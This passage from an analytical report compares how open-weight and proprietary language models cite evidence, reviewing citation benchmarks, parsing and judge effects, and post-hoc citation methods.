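| Context for these questions | 9,151 words on average | Spread evenly up to 48,000 tokens |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | One | One, written for each task |

Context length can't explain why the gap is smaller in L-CiteEval. L-CiteEval's contexts are mostly longer, and longer contexts usually widened the gap in Tang and colleagues' length experiment.

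That experiment also allows a closer comparison, since it has separate results for HotpotQA. LongBench-Cite's HotpotQA contexts are roughly 12,000 tokens long. In L-CiteEval, with contexts of 8,000 to 16,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-70B trailed GPT-4o by 6.8 points, compared with 24.8 in LongBench-Cite. Llama-3.1-8B trailed by 22.9 points, compared with 32.5. So even with the same kind of question and a similar context length, the size of the gap depended heavily on the test for the 70B model, and less so for the 8B model.

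The remaining differences are the notation, the unit of citation, the prompt and the judge. The published results are not enough to separate their effects. To separate them, researchers would need to have the open-weight models cite in both notations and score each set of answers by both methods.

A later rerun suggests that the prompt affects citation scores. Wang and colleagues rewrote the prompt to work with blocks of any size. When they had Llama-3.1-8B cite single sentences on the English part of LongBench-Cite, its citation F1 was 47.2. In Zhang and colleagues' results, the same model averaged about 20 on the corresponding groups of questions, two of which also include Chinese. Wang and colleagues also used a different judge, but its F1 scores correlated at 0.92 with GPT-4o's on 600 statements, so the judge is unlikely to be the main reason for the rise. Some of the rise may come from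 averaging F1 over statements instead of whole responses. Wang and colleagues did not rerun any proprietary model, so it is unclear whether the new prompt would narrow the gap or raise every score.

### Parsing rules

Tests in other fields show how much a parsing rule alone can change a score. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, reports that the model Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its output had to match the expected answer exactly and 80.0% when only the beginning had to match.

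Scores also depend on what the program does with answers it can't read. One of the audited tests left them out of the average, which affected nine of its ten models. When the auditors counted these answers with the worst possible mark, the affected models' scores fell by a median of 55.9 points.

Strict parsing widens the gap between open-weight and proprietary models only if the open-weight ones produce more unreadable output. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026) counts unreadable answers from several open-weight families on multiple-choice tests, and the smallest models often, but not always, have the highest rates. On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of academic knowledge, the rate fell from 31.9% for Falcon-3 1B to 1.3% for Falcon-3 7B, and from 14.5% for Gemma-3 1B to 1.3% for Gemma-3 27B. But Llama-3 had a higher rate at 3B (47.4%) than at 1B (26.0%), and Apertus had a higher rate at 70B (12.3%) than at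 8B (4.5%).

More lenient parsing can recover only what a model wrote. It would do nothing for answers without any citation, such as most of Qwen3-4B's.

### The advantage of longer citations

LongBench-Cite counts a cited passage as relevant if it supports at least one key point of the statement, and a longer passage is more likely to do so. If the evidence is in sentence 24, a model that cites sentences 22 to 27 gets full credit, while one that cites sentences 22 and 23 gets none, even though it missed by one sentence.

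On the GovReport summaries, GLM-4 outscored the trained LongCite-9B by 19 points, but its cited snippets averaged 188 tokens, compared with 86 for LongCite-9B. Zhang and colleagues write that the proprietary models' coarser citations gave them "unfair advantages" here.

Another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much citation length affects the score. They had GLM-4 cite fixed chunks of 128 tokens instead of sentence spans, which had averaged 169 tokens. Its citation F1 fell from 65.4 to 51.6 overall, and from 87.1 to 67.7 on GovReport. Its lead over GLM-4-9B shrank from 38 points to 24. If the whole loss were due to length, length would explain about a third of the original gap. The true share is probably smaller, since fixed chunks also cut sentences in half. On HotpotQA the loss was only three points, so length can't explain much of the difference between the two benchmarks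 on multi-document questions.

Short citations can score well too. When a retrieval program picked out the most relevant sentences before GLM-4 answered, the model's citation F1 rose to 79.1 with snippets of only 48 tokens, although its answers got worse.

Wang and colleagues found that the size of the citation unit can even change which model looks better. They compared statements that each cited 16 to 31 sentences in total:

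| Model | Citation F1, blocks of two sentences | Citation F1, blocks of four sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 53.6 | 54.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39.8 | 67.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.3 | 69.4 |

Part of the improvement with larger blocks comes from the scoring rule, because a larger block can contain irrelevant sentences and still count as relevant. For GPT-OSS-120B, precision rose from 0.31 with two-sentence blocks to 0.85 with sixteen-sentence blocks. But the rule isn't the only cause. Recall, which depends on all the cited text together, peaked at a block size smaller than the largest in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and citation volume.

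These results are evidence against the idea that sentence-level citation exaggerates the proprietary models' lead. Small units usually hurt the larger models more, so they should hurt proprietary models too if those behave like large open-weight ones. All four models tested were open-weight, however, so this is only an analogy. Choosing the best block size for each task also barely changed the gap between the largest and smallest models. GPT-OSS-120B led Llama-3.1-8B by 15.9 points with single sentences and by 15.3 with the chosen sizes.

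### How well judges agree with people

Zhang and colleagues rated 150 responses by hand, which contained 1,064 statements and 909 citations. They used Cohen's kappa to measure how well each automatic judge agreed with these ratings. Kappa is 0 when two raters agree no more than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree.

| Judge | Kappa, recall | Kappa, precision | Same decision as people, recall (%) | Same decision as people, precision (%) |
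|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.544 | 0.655 | 75.0 | 88.8 |
| ALCE's method | 0.247 | 0.146 | 64.7 | 47.4 |

GPT-4o is the better judge, though it still disagreed with people on a quarter of the recall decisions. The figures for ALCE count partial support as no support, because its entailment model can't give a partial score. When GPT-4o's partial-support ratings are counted the same way, its kappa for recall is 0.593.

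ALCE's method also gave scores about half as high as people did, with a citation F1 of 30.8 for GLM-4 and 42.0 for LongCite-8B. The gap between the two models shrank from 22 points to 11, but GLM-4 had 73% of LongCite-8B's score both times. A stricter scoring method can therefore shrink a gap in points without changing the ratio between the models. Between LongBench-Cite and L-CiteEval, however, the ratio did change, with GLM-4-9B going from 38% of GPT-4o's score on multi-document questions to 80%. L-CiteEval uses a different entailment model from ALCE, but it would have to treat GLM-4-9B and GPT-4o very differently to produce this change by itself.

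Random errors by a judge make scores noisier without favouring either group, so a judge widens the gap only if it is harsher on the open-weight models' citations. This could have happened in LongBench-Cite. Zhang and colleagues observed that GPT-4o scored citations lower than people did because the snippets often contained unclear references such as "he" or "our method". A short snippet is more likely to leave out the sentence that explains such a reference, and, excluding the specially trained models, the two smallest open-weight models cited the shortest snippets. Nobody has measured how much this lowered their scores.

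Human ratings aren't a perfect standard either. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2025) compared human and GPT-4o ratings of 45 submissions to an evaluation of search-based answering systems. The ratings differed mainly on partial support. Another person who reviewed the disagreements sided with GPT-4o more often than with the original human judge, who had sometimes read the passages carelessly.

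A scorer that agrees well with human labels on one dataset may agree poorly on another. Ding, Nannapaneni and De la Cruz Weinstein (2026), in *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?*, audited eight automatic scorers on 1,610 human-labelled examples from four datasets. They measured the probability that a scorer ranks a supported statement above an unsupported one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. One entailment model was the best of the eight on short claims, at 0.90, but fell to 0.53 on a dataset of long answers, where BERTScore, a measure of similarity in meaning, was best at 0.91. The same entailment model was best again on another set of long answers. None of the eight was close to the best on all four datasets.

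Claude Opus 4.8, tested as a judge on the same four datasets, scored between 0.73 and 0.92 and never fell to the level of guessing. It cost about a hundred times as much, and 15% of the sampled examples had no score because its output was misformatted and could not be read. In a separate test on 160 examples, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4 agreed with each other far more (kappa of 0.83) than with people (about 0.47), so two judge models can agree and both be wrong.

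Ding and colleagues did not test whether a poor scorer changes the ranking of the systems it scores. Their audit is a reason to distrust small differences between models, but it doesn't show that a better scorer would close the gap.

### What the test cannot explain

Simple notation did not help every open-weight model. In L-CiteEval, Qwen2-57B still trailed GPT-4o by more than 42 points on multi-document questions. On CITECONTROL, which also uses simple notation and needs no judge, Llama-3.1-8B trailed the much newer GPT-5.2 by almost 33 points of recall on multi-step questions. Qwen3-32B came much closer to GPT-5-mini, so a fairer test would probably show a small gap for some open-weight models and a large gap for others.

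### Should an unreadable citation score zero?

Whether a correct citation that the parser can't read deserves a zero depends on what the score is for. Suppose a legal research tool turns `[22-23]` into a link to those two sentences. If the model writes "(sentences 22 to 23)" instead, no link appears, and a reader has to search the document to check the claim. For that reader the citation has failed, and a zero is fair. The developer could fix this by changing the parser, but only if the model makes the same mistake consistently.

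A score of zero is misleading when researchers use it to say what a model knows or where its answers come from. The model in this example found the right sentences and identified them correctly. Zhang and colleagues' claim about weak evidence search and Tang and colleagues' claim that models answer from memory both require a score that gives credit for such citations.

### A fairer comparison

One remedy is to publish strict and lenient scores side by side. The strict score would count only citations in the prescribed notation, and the lenient score would count any citation a person could follow. Researchers should also report how many answers the program could read, and keep the unreadable ones in the average.

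*OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)* (2026), a test of knowledge about Taiwan, shows why the two scores should stay separate. Until October 2026, its public scoreboard used the answer in a prescribed box or, if there was no box, an option letter found elsewhere in the text. This meant strict scoring for a model that always used the box and lenient scoring for one that never did. The scoreboard now lists both scores.

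Citations should also be the same length. Researchers could give every model the same numbered blocks and compare statements that cite similar amounts of text, as Wang and colleagues did. They should test more than one block size, because the ranking of models can change with it.

Prompts should include several demonstrations. With too few, a low score may only mean that the model has not learned an unfamiliar notation, as Mistral-Orca-7B's large gain from two demonstrations suggests.

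Constrained decoding could remove the remaining syntax errors. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) reports that small models followed a required data structure in 79% to 93% of outputs without the constraint and in 100% with it. The constraint can correct a number written as text, but it can't supply an action that the model left out. It could likewise guarantee that a citation points to a valid span, but not that the span is the right one.

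The prompt should already describe the format that the constraint enforces. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) proves that the constraint does no harm as long as the prompt and the expected format stay the same. Citing passages by number is also safer than quoting them. *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation* found that models often produce quotations that differ from the source by a few tokens, which an exact match would reject. Researchers can constrain any open-weight model directly, but for a proprietary model they are limited to the options its developer offers.

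The comparison also needs more than one judge. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (Leung, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested eight judge models on 624 citations, many with deliberate errors. The judges decided whether each source was relevant and whether it supported the claim. Their agreement with human-reviewed labels (kappa) ranged from 0.32 to 0.64 on relevance and from 0.58 to 0.70 on support. No judge was best at both, and the most expensive ones were not reliably better. Judges with similar overall accuracy also differed in how often they accepted bad citations or rejected good ones.

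The judges should come from different developers and should not be among the models being compared. Since judges can agree and still be wrong, people should check a sample of citations from every dataset, including some by open-weight models with no special training in citation.

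## Whether the dividing line is open weights, size or training

Among models from 2025 and 2026, whether a model's weights are open does not by itself reliably predict how well it cites evidence. Some proprietary models cite worse than open-weight ones, and an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters cites better on most tasks than an older one with 72 billion. Differences in training probably explain more of these exceptions than size does, although size matters considerably among small models. The best proprietary models still lead in most tests, and by a wide margin when models must mark their evidence on a page.

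Publishing a model's parameters doesn't change what the model writes, so any difference between open-weight and proprietary models in how they cite evidence must come from other things that tend to differ between them, such as size, training and test conditions. Developers rarely disclose the size or training data of proprietary models, so the most useful comparisons are between models from one developer and between open-weight models of known size.

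### CiteVQA: marking the evidence on the page

*CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on 1,897 questions about 711 PDFs in English and Chinese, which average 41 pages. Half the questions come with one document and the rest with several. The model reads the pages as images. After each piece of evidence, it has to give the page number and the coordinates of a box around a complete paragraph, table, figure or note.

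Ma and colleagues also used models to build the benchmark. The models gathered related pieces of evidence and wrote questions about them, and the researchers discarded any question that a strong open-weight model could answer without the documents. They then hid one piece of evidence at a time and labelled it crucial if a model could no longer answer. About 70% of the crucial pieces are text, and most of the others are tables.

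Each response receives three scores:

- **Answer:** a judge model compares the answer with the reference answer and gives it 0 to 5.
- **Relevance:** the judge rates how well the boxed evidence supports the answer, also from 0 to 5.
- **Box recall:** this is the share of crucial pieces that the model's boxes match. Two boxes match if their overlap is at least half of the total area they cover, so boxes of equal size must share two-thirds of their area.

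The joint score is 1 if the answer scores at least 4 and either relevance is at least 4 or box recall is at least 0.6. Otherwise it is 0. The relevance criterion allows credit for evidence that supports the answer but was not labelled as crucial.

One question asks for the hourly rates of two roles if a contract runs for all its optional years. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 both gave the right rates, starting at $170 and $147. Gemini drew its box around the table of rates for the optional years and earned the joint credit. GPT-5.4 drew its box around a different price table, where the first rate was $145, and earned none.

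In the results below, page recall is the share of crucial-evidence pages that the model cited. All scores are out of 100. In the name of a mixture-of-experts model, such as "35B-A3B", the second number is how many billions of parameters the model uses for each token.

| Model | Answer | Page recall | Box recall | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 86.1 | 87.9 | 66.0 | 76.0 |
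| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.5 | 91.8 | 45.4 | 65.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 83.4 | 31.0 | 59.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.2 | 90.3 | 27.4 | 47.0 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 81.3 | 64.4 | 28.5 | 44.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 71.5 | 69.3 | 18.2 | 33.7 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 49.9 | 7.7 | 17.5 |
| GLM-5V-Turbo | 49.6 | 46.5 | 14.9 | 12.8 |
| **Larger open-weight** | | | | |
| Qwen3-VL-235B-A22B | 72.3 | 57.8 | 11.3 | 22.5 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 69.8 | 49.1 | 11.6 | 20.2 |
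| Kimi K2.5 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 6.2 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 76.5 | 45.3 | 5.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 75.6 | 47.3 | 5.3 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 72.3 | 60.7 | 6.6 | 17.3 |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 73.6 | 35.6 | 3.9 | 14.8 |
| **Smaller open-weight** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 65.0 | 21.8 | 1.6 | 11.1 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 76.4 | 25.5 | 1.7 | 10.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 62.2 | 16.9 | 3.5 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 61.2 | 31.1 | 1.0 | 7.5 |
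| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | 48.4 | 22.6 | 3.0 | 6.2 |

The proprietary models averaged 78.5 on answers and 44.4 on the joint score. The larger open-weight models averaged 73.5 and 18.5, and the smaller ones 62.6 and 8.7. The larger open-weight models scored about five points lower than the proprietary ones on answers, but their joint score was less than half as high.

The judge, Qwen3-VL-235B, was also the best open-weight model in the test. Human experts rated 200 samples, and their average scores were within 0.16 points of the judge's on the five-point scale. The comparison covers only responses from GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, so it can't show whether the judge scored its own responses too highly.

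### Exceptions among the proprietary models

Qwen3.6-Plus, a proprietary model from Alibaba, answered almost as well as Gemini 3.1 Pro, but its joint score was 17.5, slightly lower than that of Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-397B. GLM-5V-Turbo, from Zhipu AI, scored below all seven of the larger open-weight models, partly because its answers were poor. Both developers also release open-weight models, and there is no sign here that their closed models cite better.

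Google's models show the opposite pattern. The joint score of its open-weight Gemma 4 31B was 20.2, close to the scores of the other large open-weight models and far below that of any Gemini model. Google has not published the size of Gemini, so either size or training could explain the gap.

Joint scores also changed greatly between versions of the same proprietary model. GPT rose from 33.7 in version 5.2 to 59.0 in version 5.4, although some of that gain came from better answers, which rose from 71.5 to 87.1. Better answers explain less of Gemini's gain, since its joint score rose by 29 points between 2.5 Pro and 3.1 Pro while its answer score rose by only 4. All four models are proprietary, so the developers must have changed something other than access, but outsiders can't tell how much of the change was in training.

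### How much depends on drawing boxes

CiteVQA may partly measure how well a model can give coordinates, a skill that citing text doesn't require. To check this, Ma and colleagues sorted the responses with a joint score of 0 by cause. Imprecise boxes caused 1% to 5% of the failures, and citations of the wrong page or element caused 35% to 52%. The rest were wrong answers. Ma and colleagues conclude that when a model answers correctly but still fails, it has usually cited the wrong evidence.

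These ranges can't cover all 20 models. If the judge gave whole-number grades, Qwen3.6-Plus must have answered at least 65% of the questions correctly to average 85.9. It earned the joint credit on 17.5% of them, so bad citations caused at least 57% of its failures, slightly more than the ranges allow.

The error categories also mix different causes. A response without any box counts as citing the wrong page, so some wrong-page errors are format failures. A box that misses the right paragraph counts as citing the wrong element, even if the model identified the right paragraph and got the coordinates wrong. GPT-5.4's answer about the contract looks like such a case, because it gave the correct rates and must have taken them from the right table.

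Page recall is a better check because citing a page doesn't require drawing a box. Gemini 2.5 Pro cited the right pages slightly more often than Gemini 3.1 Pro did, but its boxes matched less than half as many of the crucial pieces. Nearly all of the newer model's gain therefore came from marking evidence within a page. The proprietary models averaged 73 for page recall, compared with 49 for the larger open-weight models and 24 for the smaller ones. The gap is much wider when boxes are scored.

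Image quality may explain some of the remaining difference between the groups, as Ma and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the open-weight models received pages shrunk to at most 1,024 pixels a side, while GPT and Qwen3.6-Plus received full-resolution pages. When the researchers halved the number of pixels for Qwen3-VL-235B, its joint score fell from 22.5 to 11.8, but its answer score fell only from 72.3 to 66.8. Image quality can't explain most of the difference, because Seed 2.0 Pro, a proprietary model from ByteDance, received the same shrunken images as the open-weight models and had a joint score of 44.1. Qwen3.6-Plus scored only 17.5 with full-resolution images.

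The prompt for questions about a single document may have confused some models too. It defines x as the horizontal coordinate and y as the vertical one, but in its example the box around a table title is 14 units wide and 306 high. A line of text would have that shape only if x and y were swapped.

CiteVQA is good evidence that a model can give a correct answer with the wrong citation. But it doesn't reliably indicate the size of the gap in text, where a model can cite a numbered passage without locating it on a page.

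### Citing images by number

In *MMLongCite*, every page image, photograph, video frame or text passage in the context has an index number, and models cite these numbers instead of boxes. *MMLongCite* tested 28 models on 2,280 items with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens, and GPT-5.2 judged the responses. It excluded GPT and Claude as test subjects because those services accept too few images per request, so the proprietary models are all from Google and ByteDance.

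The table gives citation F1 for nine of the models. In the "hidden item" tasks, the model must find a few relevant images or passages among many others.

| Model | Single document | Several sources | Hidden item | Video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proprietary** | | | | |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.4 | 84.0 | 75.1 | 71.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.1 | 87.2 | 81.3 | 71.7 |
| Seed 2.0 Pro | 70.6 | 76.6 | – | 54.6 |
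| Seed 2.0 Lite | 51.2 | 66.1 | – | 42.7 |
| **Open-weight** | | | | |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 71.3 | 80.5 | 67.4 | 56.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 63.5 | 72.6 | 55.9 | 54.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 56.3 | 59.8 | 49.1 | 56.0 |
| Gemma 4 E4B (8B) | 44.0 | 67.9 | 45.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 28.6 | 33.1 | 17.9 | 38.9 |

Qwen3.5-122B cited slightly better than Seed 2.0 Pro in all three tasks given to both, but in CiteVQA its joint score was a third of Seed 2.0 Pro's. On single documents, it reached 86% of Gemini 3 Pro's score. CiteVQA also requires a correct answer, which explains part of the difference between the benchmarks, but the open-weight model clearly looks much better when it can cite a number.

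A harder version of the test joined 4 or 16 images into one large picture, and the model still had to cite the original image numbers. On one set of document questions, Gemini 3 Pro's F1 fell from 87.1 to 84.7 with four images per picture and to 63.8 with sixteen. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's fell from 56.9 to 33.7 and then 20.7. The task required no drawing, so the older open-weight model was also worse at locating information in a crowded image. That may have lowered similar models' scores in CiteVQA.

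According to the researchers, open-weight models generally have lower recall than precision, while proprietary models balance the two better. Qwen3.5-122B's recall was 9 points below its precision on single documents and 22 points below on video. But the proprietary Seed 2.0 Pro had similar gaps of 8 and 27 points, and the open-weight Gemma 4 E4B had higher recall than precision on every task. The better balance is more typical of Gemini than of proprietary models in general.

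The researchers also report that answer correctness and citation quality diverge in models of 7 billion parameters or fewer. On the hidden-item tasks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 51.2 for correctness but only 17.9 for citation F1, while the smaller Qwen3.5-4B scored 58.0 and 55.9. Gemma 4 E4B, with 8 billion parameters, scored higher for citations than for correctness on several sources, at 67.9 to 42.8. A wide gap between the two scores is therefore common in small models but not inevitable.

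### Size against training

Alibaba's Qwen models come in many sizes and three generations, so they offer the best comparison of the effects of size and training. The table gives their citation F1 on MMLongCite's single-document questions.

| Parameters | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL | Qwen3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B | – | 24.8 | 35.2 |
| 3B to 4B | 5.9 | 50.3 | 63.5 |
| 7B to 9B | 28.6 | 55.9 | 58.1 |
| 30B to 32B | 38.0 | 59.5 | – |
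| 72B | 56.3 | – | – |
| 122B to 235B | – | 66.0 | 71.3 |

Within Qwen2.5-VL, going from 3 to 72 billion parameters raised the score by 50 points. Moving two generations forward while staying at 3 to 4 billion parameters raised it by 58. Size matters most among the smallest models. In Qwen3-VL, the score rose 25 points from 2B to 4B but only 16 more from 4B to 235B. In Qwen3.5, the 4B model scored higher than the 9B model.

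The researchers describe steady improvement with size in Qwen2.5-VL and Qwen3-VL, but this holds only for the two kinds of document question. On the hidden-item tasks, for example, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.8, below the 4B version's 39.6.

The table doesn't isolate the effect of training, because a new generation can also bring a new architecture. Newer models also didn't always score higher. In CiteVQA, Qwen3.5-27B and Qwen3-VL-32B had the same joint score, and Qwen3.5-397B scored lower than the older Qwen3-VL-235B. Whatever improved citing numbers did little for drawing boxes, which suggests that developers may need to train each form of citation separately.

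CiteVQA also shows that the number of parameters a model uses for each token matters more than its total. The five smaller models it tested have between 8 and 35 billion parameters, but none uses more than 9 billion for each token. Gemma 4 31B, which uses all its parameters, scored 20.2, compared with 6.2 for Gemma 4 26B-A4B. Above 9 billion parameters per token, size made little difference, and Qwen3.5-397B scored only one point more than Qwen3.5-27B.

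Training can teach a small model to locate evidence on a page. Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B on 3,000 examples made with their own method and gave it a tool for zooming in on a page and reading the text. It then scored 82.8 out of 100 for roughly locating the evidence on about 200 questions from a financial benchmark. Without this training, the same model had a box recall of only 1.0 in CiteVQA. The size of the gain from training is unknown because the CiteVQA test also used different questions, stricter scoring and no zoom tool.

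Reasoning before the answer improves some models' citations and worsens others', as o1-mini's poor citations in 2024 already suggested. On MMLongCite's single documents, reasoning raised the correctness of Xiaomi's open-weight MiMo-VL-7B-RL from 55.3 to 61.6 but lowered its citation recall from 46.0 to 33.1. For GLM-4.6V, which is also open-weight, it raised correctness from 64.5 to 70.9 and citation recall from 53.1 to 58.5.

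Size has a mixed effect on text citations too. In Buchmann and Gurevych's tests, Llama-3.3-70B cited no better than Llama-3.1-8B. Wang and colleagues found that small citation units usually hurt larger models more than smaller ones, so a benchmark that uses small units can miss some of the benefit of size.

### Quoting from research papers

*ResearchQA* (Imran and Solanky, 2026) compared two open-weight and six proprietary models on text. The models answered 100 questions about scientific papers using passages from a retrieval program, and had to support each claim with a quotation. A program checked whether the quotations appeared in the paper, after correcting for errors in the text extracted from the PDF.

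In the table, "real quotations" is the share of a model's quotations that appear in the paper. "Coverage" is the share of the required sections from which the model quoted an accepted passage. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Access | Real quotations (%) | Coverage (%) | Factual accuracy of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Proprietary | 84.5 | 84.3 | 4.80 |
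| GLM-4.7 | Open-weight | 84.0 | 77.6 | 4.91 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Proprietary | 83.5 | 91.3 | 4.99 |
| GPT-5.4 | Proprietary | 83.4 | 90.2 | 4.97 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Proprietary | 81.7 | 95.5 | 5.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Proprietary | 80.9 | 87.6 | 4.98 |
| GPT-4.1 | Proprietary | 78.6 | 75.5 | 4.91 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Open-weight | 70.0 | 63.6 | 4.75 |

GLM-4.7 quoted as reliably as the best proprietary models, while GPT-OSS-120B quoted the least reliably of the eight. These two open-weight models differed more on real quotations than any two proprietary models did. GLM-4.7 had lower coverage than five of the proprietary models, so its main weakness was that it missed evidence. Gemini 3.1 Pro may have had an advantage on coverage because it wrote the questions and chose the accepted passages.

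Some questions contained a false premise, and a model passed if it refused to answer or if all its quotations were real. The pass rates are consistent with 23 such questions, which would mean that GLM-4.7 and GPT-5.4 each passed 18, each Claude model passed 17, and GPT-OSS-120B passed 11. With so few questions, only GPT-OSS-120B's gap from the others is large enough to mean much.

This test is easier than those that judge support, because a real quotation can still fail to support its claim. But its results agree with those of Banerjee and colleagues, where GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5, while GPT-OSS-120B almost never cited complete evidence. In both tests, which open-weight model was used mattered more than whether a model was open-weight or proprietary.

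### Research reports with web links

A research agent has to find its own sources on the web before citing them. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote reports with links. A program fetched each linked page, and a judge model decided whether the page was relevant and whether it supported the facts in the claim. The averages below give each model equal weight, with the range in brackets.

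| | Proprietary (11 models) | Open-weight (3 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Queries that produced a cited report (%) | 95 (83–100) | 29 (17–40) |
| Links that worked (%) | 98 (94–100) | 88 (81–100) |
| Relevant pages (%) | 89 (81–96) | 65 (61–69) |
| Claims supported by the page (%) | 55 (39–77) | 37 (24–51) |

The open-weight and proprietary models differed most in whether they produced a cited report at all. The open-weight models also made fewer searches and other tool calls (7 to 60, compared with 73 to 211), which should have made accuracy easier. When Onweller and colleagues let models make up to 150 tool calls instead of 2, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

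One open-weight model, Mistral's Pixtral Large, had 51% of its claims supported, more than GPT-5.4, GPT-5 Mini or either Gemini model, but it completed only 17% of the queries. Onweller and colleagues describe a set of 130 queries, yet every success rate is a multiple of one-thirtieth, which suggests that each model was tested on 30. If so, Pixtral Large's score is based on five reports.

The other two open-weight models were GPT-OSS-120B and Llama 4 Maverick. The test included no Qwen, GLM, Kimi or DeepSeek model, so it provides little evidence of what the best open-weight models can do.

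Larger or newer proprietary models did not consistently have a higher share of their claims supported. Anthropic's small Claude Haiku 4.5 had 69% of its claims supported and the larger Claude Opus 4.6 had 54%, while the older Opus 4.5 had the highest share of all, at 77%. The scoring may also favour some writing styles, because when several sentences share one link at the end of a passage, the program checks each sentence against that link.

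### The same model in a search product

A model that can cite well may still give a user no sources. *The Attribution Crisis in LLM Search Results* (Strauss, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 14,000 answers from 11 proprietary search systems, collected in March and April 2025. Gemini gave no clickable source in 92% of its answers, GPT-4o in 25% and Perplexity's Sonar in 11%.

For Gemini, part of the reason was that 34% of its answers involved no recorded search. Strauss and colleagues also counted only links within the text of the answer, so they would have missed any sources the service returned separately. One of the two Gemini systems used 2.5 Pro, which had the second-highest page recall of the 20 models in CiteVQA, so it could evidently point to the right page when a prompt required it.

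Strauss and colleagues also measured how many more citations a system gave for each additional page it visited. The figure ranged from 0.19 to 0.45 and varied more among one provider's systems than between providers. Two Sonar systems were near opposite ends of that range. How a company sets up a product can therefore matter as much as which company made the model. The study did not check whether the citations supported the answers, and it included no system that its provider offered as open-weight.

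### The newest open-weight models

There is little evidence on text citation for the open-weight models released in 2026. GLM-5.2 has a result on the news questions, but a search of recent papers found no comparable scores for Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) compares two kinds of web-search answers, those based on ordinary retrieval and those from an agent that chose its own searches. The agent's answers won 56% to 69% of the comparisons, depending on the type of question. Those win rates don't show whether the citations were correct.

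Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Kimi acknowledges that it performs worse overall than Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Decoder reports that the model's accuracy on an index of factual reliability rose from 33% to 46%, and its rate of made-up answers from 39% to 51%. The closest evidence on its citations is the older Kimi K2.5's low joint score in CiteVQA.

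## What a comparison of answers alone leaves out

A ranking by answer accuracy shows which model is right more often, but not whether readers can check the answers. Some models change rank when a score covers both.

People can reasonably disagree about whether that is a fault in the ranking. Some think accuracy measures the model itself, and software can add citations later. Others think an answer nobody can check is worth less, so rankings should score answers and citations together. The first view is strongest where citations added by software have been as good as those the model writes itself. So far, that evidence comes mainly from one proprietary model, with less from small open-weight models.

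### Adding citations afterwards

Zhang and colleagues used GLM-4 to compare nine ways of producing citations on LongBench-Cite. The table shows five of them. "Correctness kept" is the correctness ratio.

| Method | Correctness kept (%) | Citation F1 | Citation length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, whole context | 95 | 65.4 | 169 |
| One pass, retrieved sentences only | 79 | 79.1 | 48 |
| Post-hoc, model searches the whole context | 100 | 57.3 | 147 |
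| Post-hoc, model cites retrieved chunks | 100 | 63.8 | 128 |
| Post-hoc, CoF | 100 | 65.8 | 89 |

The post-hoc methods kept answers just as correct because GLM-4 did not change its finished answers when adding citations. On average, citations from CoF, the method used to create the LongCite training data, scored as well as those GLM-4 wrote in one pass and were about half as long.

Results varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On the fifty real-use queries, CoF had a citation F1 of 66.1, compared with 47.1 for the single pass, and its answers scored 10 points higher. The single pass led by about 8 points on GovReport, DuReader and the single-document questions, although its longer citations may explain part of that lead.

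CoF also has drawbacks. It needs a retrieval program and several calls to the model, and Zhang and colleagues point out that post-hoc methods make users wait longer.

This comparison used only GLM-4, so it doesn't show that a small open-weight model could do the same. Software handles only part of CoF. The model still has to choose the supporting sentences and write their numbers, and small open-weight models did both badly in LongBench-Cite.

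Methods that don't rely on the model to write citations look more promising for these models. ContextCite's reruns produced far better citations for Llama-3.1-8B than the model wrote itself. OmniTrace, which Yan and colleagues developed, avoids reruns by reading the model's attention while the model writes its answer. Attention is the set of internal weights that control how much each part of the input contributes to the next token. On documents, OmniTrace scored an F1 of 0.48 against evidence marked by people for Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, compared with 0.22 for the model's own citations.

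OmniTrace needs access to the attention weights, so outsiders can't use it on a model that runs only through its developer's service. Open-weight models have an advantage if citations come from software, because anyone can build this kind of tool for them.

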